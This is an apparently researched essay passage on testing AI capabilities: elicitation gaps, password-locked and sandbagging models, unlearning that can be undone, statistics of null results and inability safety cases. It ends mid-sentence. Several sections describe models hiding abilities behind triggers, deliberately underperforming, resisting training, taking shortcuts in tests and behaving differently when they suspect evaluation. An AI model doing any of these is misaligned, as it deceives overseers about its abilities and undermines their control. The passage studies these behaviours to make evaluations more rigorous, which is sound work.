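Calling the figure a lower bound accounts for only one source of error, and others can push it either way. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models of the time, because few tasks were hard enough to test them. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to allow for this. Counting the people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error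 in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time for the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but those versions varied only the estimates of how long people take. When AISI varied the computation instead, the trend for hacking tasks over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Estimates of the speed of progress therefore seem fairly robust to mistakes about how long people take, but less robust to testing models with too little computation.

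A horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR used, mainly software work with a clear measure of success. METR found that horizons for tasks involving a computer's screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, largely because models were bad at seeing what was on it. The November report added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

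Those failures also set only a lower bound on the model's ability, since a better scaffold might produce a useful design. But the usual ways of eliciting better performance depend heavily on the model distinguishing good attempts from bad ones, which it mostly can't do on tasks like these. An elicitation gap as large as the one AISI found in hacking therefore seems less likely here, though nobody has measured it.

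### What published studies have tested

Academic researchers also often publish statements about what AI can't do, and a developer might be tempted to cite them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Misha Salahshoor examined how far the models tested in such studies trail the best available ones. They searched more than 112,000 records published since 2022 in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and found 18,574 papers that tested a language model. They could read the full text of 4,766 and relied on abstracts for the rest.

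The comparison uses an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best model publicly available at the time. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap in the median paper was growing by about 4 points a year.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full-text papers give the test date. For most of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful in general, or the estimates may make the gap look bigger than it was, but the published models were behind in both cases.

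Most of this gap arises because the researchers tested an older or cheaper model, which has different weights, so it is not an elicitation gap in the sense used so far. How they ran the model they did have is a separate problem, which is harder to measure because so few papers describe it. Of the full-text papers about models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% say whether this reasoning was switched on. By the audit's estimate, about half of all abstracts present their conclusions as applying to AI in general.

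Small omissions of this kind could add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a test that falls short in nine respects, such as the model, the tools and the prompt, each cutting performance by 10%. If the effects were independent, only 39% of the performance would remain (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). They admit that the effects are not independent, since extra computation, for example, can partly make up for a poor scaffold. They also didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change with a better model or set-up, and some of the reported failures may well be real limits on what the models can do.

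A developer that cites a published failure as evidence that its own model cannot do something needs to know which model the researchers tested and how they tested it. Nearly four in five of the papers on reasoning models do not report whether the model was allowed to reason.

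## Abilities that appear after fine-tuning, and abilities a model hides

A tester who relies on prompts and scaffolds has to find the right ones and can't try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Fine-tuning avoids much of this search, because the tester needs only examples of success or a way to reward it.

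The developer in the running case could have trained its model on solved examples of software flaws before release. If the model had still failed, that would have been better evidence that it lacked the ability than a failed prompt. Success would have been harder to interpret, since training can create an ability as well as reveal one. Researchers get around this problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so that they know it is there, and then testing which methods bring it back.

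### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They started with capable models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them on good answers to prompts with the password and a weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The weaker model usually had about a billion parameters. The trained model imitated the weaker one unless it received the password. The researchers could measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, and then try to recover that ability without the password.

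The hidden abilities were writing code, solving mathematical problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

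The recovery also spread to other subjects. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas, and demonstrations of one kind of task could unlock another, even when the researchers had used a different password for each. Teaching probably doesn't explain these results, since one worked solution can't teach a model to program. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

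Demonstrations from a mediocre model worked less well. The locked model became better than the model it learned from, but often stayed well short of its own hidden ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When explaining faulty code, the locked models fell short even with good demonstrations, probably because they could not imitate the demonstrations closely.

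When nobody can supply a good demonstration but people can still tell a good answer from a bad one, a tester can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce. The developer in the running case would have had the same difficulty because its model found no flaws, so the training would have had to begin with easier programs.

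### Which methods find a hidden ability

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods for bringing out abilities that models hide. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the results, saying that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring the abilities out but activation steering failed. Activation steering changes the signals inside a model while it runs, without changing its weights. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuning methods as generally the most effective of those compared.

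*Reference-Grafting* has since changed the verdict on steering with a different method, which matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models. An adjustment derived from one set of questions also worked on another, so the method was probably not simply supplying answers. The method recovered nothing from models treated with circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Success against one kind of lock is therefore weak evidence of success against other kinds.

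In all these experiments the testers knew that the model was hiding something, but a developer with a new model doesn't know whether it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at AISI, set up a contest to see whether testers could find out. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its capabilities. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify which ones did.

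The red team made both sandbaggers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, training them to imitate one with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came first. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its "password" was the indentation of the list of tools. It did badly with the usual four spaces and better with two. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

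In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged only Oak correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Some of this confidence may have been feigned, because the scoring rules rewarded strong opinions. The team suspected Yew because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and mistook the model's real limitations for signs of concealment.

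In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It now got two of the five right. It caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it also changed its mind about Oak. The team had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking demonstration, and training it on other tasks had not improved its hacking, so the testers wrongly became less suspicious. Taylor and colleagues later tested the methods more thoroughly with the identities known:

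| Method | Where a model was sandbagging | Where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records of the tests | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Oak gained 8 points on hacking, Cedar gained little | Gains often as large |
| Looking for internal signs of deception | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak | False alarms |
| Training on one correct demonstration of the same task | Full recovery in both models | Gains of 10 points in some cases |
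| Training on a different task | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak | Some gains |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Scores 9% higher on average | Scores 4% higher on average |

Training against refusals failed, which contradicts earlier studies, including Hofstätter's. Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test.

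Training on a single demonstration was clearly the best method, but its results were hard to interpret. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises from one demonstration, but only 13 when the researchers supplied its password. The other roughly 22 points could be ability that the ordinary prompts had failed to bring out, or something the demonstration taught. At tic-tac-toe, one demonstration took most of the models, including benign ones, close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

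Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they advise developers to train the model on the task in question. This is reasonable advice for a developer that only wants to know how well its model can do. Such a developer doesn't need to know why the first score was low, as long as it can rule out the tic-tac-toe explanation.

### Removed knowledge and knowledge that was never there

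Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model through further training, which researchers call unlearning. The developer may then want to say that the model no longer has the knowledge, and ordinary tests will usually support that claim.

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The eight resulting versions scored between 24% and 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The best attacks using prompts raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%. The best attacks that altered the model's weights or internal signals brought seven of the versions back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had left it barely able to write fluently. Fine-tuning could undo the most advanced methods in as few as 16 steps, each a single round of adjustments to the weights.

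These scores may overstate how much knowledge came back, because some of the recovery may have been in the ability to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a person who knows no biology can score 46% on the same test by always choosing the longest answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cleaner experiment. They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so any it got right beyond chance must still have been in the weights. They measured

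recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. As a check, the researchers invented birthdays for imaginary people. After training on some of these birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance.

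Their definition of removal is much stricter than a low test score. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In other words, somebody who examined the final weights would learn nothing about which answer was correct. A high recovery rate shows that a procedure has failed this standard, but a low one doesn't prove that it has passed, because the model might hide each fact in a different place. The experiment also works only for separate facts. Finding software flaws is a skill, and nobody can divide it into parts that are no help in learning one another.

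Training on unrelated material can restore what a model seemed to have lost. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that training on ordinary web text returned scores to about their original level, in most cases within 100 steps. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In networks that had learned logical clauses, unrelated fine-tuning moved the weights back along the path they had taken during the erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the natural comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten material, which ideally should not recover that material.

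O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out documents that might contain hazardous biological knowledge. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did poorly on tests of the hazardous material, and no better than chance on a version without listed choices. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, covering about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not improve their scores on the hazardous material.

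Filtering gave very different results from unlearning, but the filtered models lacked only the knowledge. They could still find and use an answer when a passage in the prompt contained it. A developer could fairly say that such a model doesn't know certain facts, but would need other evidence to say that the model couldn't help someone who already had those facts.

The difference between suppressed and absent knowledge can also be a matter of degree. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted, and then taught them the full grammar again. The networks relearned most kinds of deleted rule much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after long enough fine-tuning. The exception was the simplest rules, which a new network learned within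 a few steps, while a fine-tuned one took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Quick relearning is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge only if a new model would have been slower.

Looking inside the model would be simpler. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) compared a model's internal activity on questions that named a subject with its activity on the same questions without the name. The differences pointed in similar directions when the model had learned about the subject and scattered when it hadn't. This distinguished Harry Potter from authors invented for a benchmark in all ten models tested.

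Harry Potter and people who don't exist are very different subjects, though, and the researchers chose the layer of each model where the contrast was greatest. After unlearning, the same measurements were only moderately related to how easily an attacker could recover the knowledge, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. The method also applies to knowledge of named things, not to skills, so the developer could not have used it to learn whether its model could find software flaws.

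### A developer looking for the upper bound

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Testing only the released version would have revealed little about what the model could do after further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained their own versions to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

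Testing only the released model could have given a misleading picture of its biology abilities. It scored zero on one set of questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Even the fine-tuned version remained below expert level on a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside research group, it was about level with o3 on average.

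Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added at most four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought somebody searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would deter an attacker who had to go unnoticed on a live system.

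OpenAI classed o3 as below its "High" level of capability in both fields. Its internal safety group reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The study also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models without fine-tuning them. This favoured gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how much the release advanced dangerous capability.

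Few earlier published tests had gone as far in trying to find a model's upper limit, but this one produced only a better lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that more elaborate scaffolds might have helped, and that further pre-training could have restored knowledge they had filtered out. The cybersecurity result looks the least reliable, because most of the failures were general ones that a good scaffold can reduce, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. In later experiments, AISI found large gains on hacking tasks when models could work for longer.

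Their biology result also qualifies the case for filtering. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biological datasets before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been halved. Reducing the material on a subject evidently doesn't have the same effect as removing nearly all of it.

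### Planted abilities and natural ones

Most of the encouraging results about fine-tuning come from abilities that researchers hid on purpose, and these may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which probably made the ability easier to recover. The password lock was also a simple rule that the models learned late in training. In a small experiment, 18-million-parameter models locked from the beginning of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though all of them eventually unlocked. Abilities might be harder still to recover from a model that underperforms strategically rather than because of a password lock.

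Experiments with planted facts can also make unlearning look more effective than it would be on the knowledge developers want to remove. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to teach a model invented birthdays, and two of their three unlearning methods then removed them fairly well, with recovery rates below 35%. The same methods had mostly failed on facts learned in pre-training.

Fine-tuning also needs demonstrations to train on. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, nobody can write demonstrations that match it, and weaker ones may leave much of the ability hidden. Demonstrations written by another model can disrupt how a reasoning model works through a problem. Reinforcement learning avoids both difficulties but needs a reliable way to judge the answers, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. A model might also resist reinforcement learning by avoiding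 the behaviour it would reward. Jang and colleagues trained models to do this, and the models did resist.

The developer in the running case had less excuse than most for not trying both kinds of training before announcing what its model couldn't do. Published software flaws could have supplied the demonstrations, and a crash or a successful break-in would have shown which attempts had worked.

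## What follows when a test finds nothing

A developer could run every kind of test described so far, including fine-tuning, and see its model fail each time. This is a null result, meaning that the model did not show the capability the testers were looking for. To conclude that the model can't do the task, the developer has to make two separate inferences. The first is from the tries it made to how often the model would succeed if people kept trying in the same way. The second is from the methods it used to every method that somebody else might use. Statistics can support the first inference fairly well, but the developer in the running case went wrong on the second, because a method it had not used succeeded.

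### From a run of failures to a success rate

Suppose the developer gave its model 300 programs, picked at random from the kind of software it had in mind, and the model found no flaw in any of them. Let p be the model's chance of success on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a long run of failures very unlikely, and by convention statisticians rule out any value that would make it less than 5% likely. To find the highest value that survives, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

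p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 failures, the limit is about 1%. This means that if the true rate were any higher, the developer would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

If a test rules out only success rates above 1%, the model could still succeed up to about 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million with 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million attempts without a single success.

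An attacker may need only one success. The chance of getting at least one in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. If the true rate is only 0.1%, a developer who runs 300 tests has a 74% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. When OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed a hacking exercise sixteen times, those failures were consistent with a success rate of up to 17%, so one success in thirty tries should not have been surprising.

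The formula is easy to misuse. If the developer had tested ten programs thirty times each, it would still have 300 failures, but they would cover only ten programs. The model might reliably find the flaws in as many as 26% of such programs, and the developer could by chance have picked all ten from the rest.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that every try failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more out of the same tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it, and researchers can often calculate that chance from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Some prompts come much closer to working than others. If prompt i has a chance pᵢ of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of n prompts produces it is

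1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the attacker's formula again when all the chances are equal.

Most of the risk comes from the few most effective prompts, so Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, forecast how effective the best prompt would be in a much larger collection. They took the ten prompts in a test that were most likely to produce the behavior and converted each one's probability, p, into a score, −log(−log p). These scores tend to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers extended the line to the size of the larger collection.

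The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how well the most effective prompt would work among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by far more than that. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

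This improves on counting failures, but it would have helped the developer in the running case less. The chance that a model will find a software flaw over hundreds of steps is harder to calculate than the chance that it will write one sentence about chlorine. To estimate it, the developer would have to run the model many times and see at least a few successes. Jones and colleagues also kept the source of the prompts the same, and they acknowledge that real attackers adapt. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding examples of rare behaviour efficiently, points to a similar limit. No training method from earlier work beat sampling until real examples turn up and then fine-tuning on them, and the fine-tuning can't begin until there is an example.

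### From the methods tried to all the others

If the developer had run a million more tests with the same prompt and no scaffold, the 3/n limit would have fallen to about three in a million, but the researcher's scaffold would still have worked just as well. To conclude anything about other methods, the developer needs to know its detection rate, which is how often its whole procedure finds an ability the model has.

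Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, meaning that some method within an attacker's reach would bring it out reliably. Suppose also that the procedure finds the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never reports it when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability. The procedure would find it in 240 of them and miss it in 60. It would also find nothing in the 700 models that lack the ability. So 60 of the 760 null results would be wrong, which means that after a null result the chance that the model has the ability is about 8%.

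In general, if the starting probability is a and the detection rate is d,

P(ability, given a null result) = a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + 1 − a)

The answer moves a good deal as the detection rate falls:

| Detection rate | Chance of the ability after a null result, starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 7% |
| 80% | 8% | 23% |
| 50% | 18% | 43% |
| 20% | 26% | 55% |

When a procedure that detects only one in five hidden abilities finds nothing, the result barely changes the developer's estimate of whether the model has one. The last column is for a critic who thought a hidden ability more likely before the test. Because their starting estimates differ, the developer and the critic can agree about every test and still disagree about whether to release the model.

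Nobody knows how often tests detect a new model's natural abilities. Researchers have measured the detection rate mostly on abilities they planted themselves, which may be unusually easy to recover. They can count a missed natural ability only after somebody finds it, so rates estimated from experience are likely to be too high.

This doubt about the detection rate also makes repeating the test less useful. Suppose the developer thinks its procedure is equally likely to have a detection rate of 95% or 20%, and starts with a 30% chance that the model has the ability. One null result lowers that chance to 15%. If the detection rate were known to be 57.5%, the average of the two, a second independent round would lower it to 7%. Because the rate is uncertain, the second round lowers it only to 12%. A procedure that misses an ability once probably has the 20% rate and will probably miss it again,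 so the developer would do better to try a different method.

### Poor tasks and later techniques

Even a thorough procedure can measure the wrong thing. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer might argue that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They suggest testing the model on hacking puzzles, one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. Poor results support the developer's argument only if failure at the puzzles predicts failure at real attacks. They warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, and that scoring skills separately can miss what the model can do by combining them.

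Both problems could have occurred in the running case. The developer's programs might have been much better defended than the average hospital's software. Its staff also looked for one particular flaw in each program, so they might have given no credit to a model that reported a different but genuine flaw.

A null result can also go out of date as new techniques appear. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to keep improving their prompts, scaffolds and training until no known approach will predictably give a large gain. Because this depends on which approaches testers know about, they suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques, but admit that some people who find one have reasons to keep quiet. A state might also have a private collection of software flaws to train on. When a new technique appears, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can test again and withdraw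 the model if necessary, but once it has published the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly know when they are being tested. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

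A model can suspect that it is being tested without failing on purpose, and the evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose share went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one rather artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

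*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially changed its success rate, with correct and incorrect purposes moving the rate in opposite directions. All six models studied also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, which is the reverse of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe to the testers.

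In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no indication of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

All of this concerns how models behave, whereas a capability test measures what they can do. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to capability testing in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* They gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, half of them on hazardous material. When they told the models to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer could help someone do harm, accuracy fell by between 20 and 39 percentage points on the hazardous questions and by less than 4 on the harmless ones. So these models could fail selectively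 while looking competent at everything else. But they did so because the prompt told them to. Merely disclosing the evaluation tended to lower their scores on hazardous questions only slightly.

I would be wrong to treat this as evidence that models are already hiding their abilities on a large scale.

But even occasional holding back would undermine both inferences. The 3/n limit carries over to real use only if the model succeeds as often in use as it does in tests. Running more tests doesn't fix this if the model holds back whenever it suspects it is being tested. A misunderstanding could have the same effect. A model asked to find software flaws may make only a feeble attempt if it thinks it is being tested on whether it will refuse to hack.

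Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that check is getting weaker too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists some remedies, such as making tests more like real use and limiting what models learn about evaluations in training.

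### The inability argument

Developers put null results to work in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even with no safeguards around it. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks it into five premises, and each is open to objection:

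1. A model that can't do the test tasks can't carry out the harmful plans. Testers can't ask a model to build a real weapon, so they use safe substitutes, and there may be a route to harm that doesn't need the skills they tested.
2. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning. A null result supports this premise directly, provided the developer did the fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it were there. This is a claim about the detection rate. It fails if the examples are too few or too narrow, or if the model could do the task in a different way from the one demonstrated.
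4. The model will stay incapable for as long as people use it. It might learn from its users, or somebody might train published weights further.
5. The testers are about as good as attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm. They will certainly miss some, and they are unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task.

Goemans and colleagues build a more detailed version for cyberattacks and acknowledge its gaps. They offer no evidence that they have identified every relevant aspect of the test tasks, or every important reason a test might miss an ability. They also treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that using probabilities would be more honest. If a developer were 90% sure of each of the five premises above, and the premises were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five were true. The model could still be safe if a premise were false, but the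 developer could no longer use this argument to show it.

The best reply is to show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and showing that it fails even on versions much easier than the real one. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model so limited that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This reply doesn't require the testers to have found the best method, only to have come reasonably close. But the margin has to be larger than the known elicitation gaps. AISI's estimate of the longest hacking tasks that the strongest models could complete rose about sevenfold when it raised the token limit, so a model that fell short by a factor of two or three would have no real margin. Margins also shrink as models improve. OpenAI could hardly make an inability argument about cyberattacks for Astra after finding that it met the critical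 level.

Some versions of the inability argument rest on the wrong evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) pairs an example claim, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", with the fact that training makes the system refuse forbidden requests. Refusals show what a model is disposed to do, and fine-tuning can remove them, as it did with gpt-oss. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is more careful and explicitly does not claim that its sketch of an inability argument would be sufficient or sound.

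### What the developer did learn

The 300 failures in the running case still showed that the model rarely finds flaws in programs like the ones tested when people use it as the developer did. The researcher's success doesn't contradict that. A customer who planned to use the model in the same way could rely on that finding.

If a developer's tests fail to find an ability, anyone who wants it would have to do something the developer did not do. How reassuring that is depends on how hard the developer tried and which attackers it is worried about. Goemans and colleagues accept that a modest effort may be enough when the concern is an unskilled attacker. If the developer's staff spent months on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning without success, a beginner with a chat window is unlikely to do better, at least until somebody publishes a method that works. The same result is much less reassuring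 when the concern is a well-funded team with its own engineers and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws.

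## What a developer's statement about capabilities should require

The developer in the running case had evidence for one statement and published another. It had four to choose from:

- The model can do this.
- The model probably can.
- The model did not do this under stated tests.
- The model cannot do this.

Patent law suggests a good standard for saying that a model "can" do something and a fairly good one for saying that it "probably can". It helps a little with reporting failed tests and hardly at all with saying that a model "cannot" do something.

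### "Can" and "probably can"

An inventor reduces an invention to practice by making it and establishing that it works. A developer that says its model can find serious flaws should likewise have seen the model find such flaws and recognised them as serious. One success is enough for an underwater glue, because the same recipe will produce the same glue next week. A model's results vary from one run to the next, so the developer has to measure how often it succeeds. After ten successes in ten attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 74%. To say with the same confidence that the rate is above 95%, it would need 59 successes in a row.

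"Unfamiliar software" also covers a huge range of programs. If the model had found flaws only in three small C programs, the developer's claim would be like the University of California's claim to every mammal's insulin gene when it had described only one species' gene. Developers can rarely support such a broad claim by identifying what the successes have in common, because nobody can identify the feature of the weights that makes a model good at this work. They need representative examples in several programming languages, of different sizes and with different kinds of flaw. Some should be newer than the model's training data so that it can't have memorised them.

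"Probably can" suits an ability that the developer expects its model to have but hasn't demonstrated. This is similar to conception in patent law, which requires an idea complete enough that ordinary skill will turn it into a working invention. A developer could meet that standard by predicting that its model will find memory errors in most C programs of up to 10,000 lines, given a debugger and fifty attempts at each. A competent tester could check this with routine work. "The model may have applications in security" is closer to what the court in *Ariad* called an invitation for further research, since no result would count against it.

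The parallel is imperfect because inventors can conceive an invention while doubting that it will work, as the Federal Circuit held in the CRISPR dispute. Someone who says "probably" claims to have more reason for belief than for doubt. So the developer also needs grounds for its prediction, such as the model's success at the separate steps, and should preferably state a probability. It should then run the test. Patent law lets applicants file without building anything, but a developer already has its model and can usually find out. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, and 25 days later it announced that the model had reached that level.

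### Reporting a failed test

"The model did not do this" is a statement about the past, so later discoveries won't make it false, but many people will take it to mean "the model cannot do this". The developer should give enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test, much as a patent application has to teach a skilled person to make the invention.

The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models already lists such details. Companies that sign up to its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models before putting it on the market. They have to explain what the test tasks were, how they scored them, how they elicited the model's performance and, where possible, how its scores compare with people's. They also include at least five random samples of the model's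 inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The samples are useful because they can show whether the model attempted the task or refused it, but five isn't many. If the model refused in a fifth of its runs, a reader of five random samples would have about a 33% chance of seeing no refusals. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

A developer should also list the obvious things it did not try. On the evidence it had, the developer in the running case could have published something like this:

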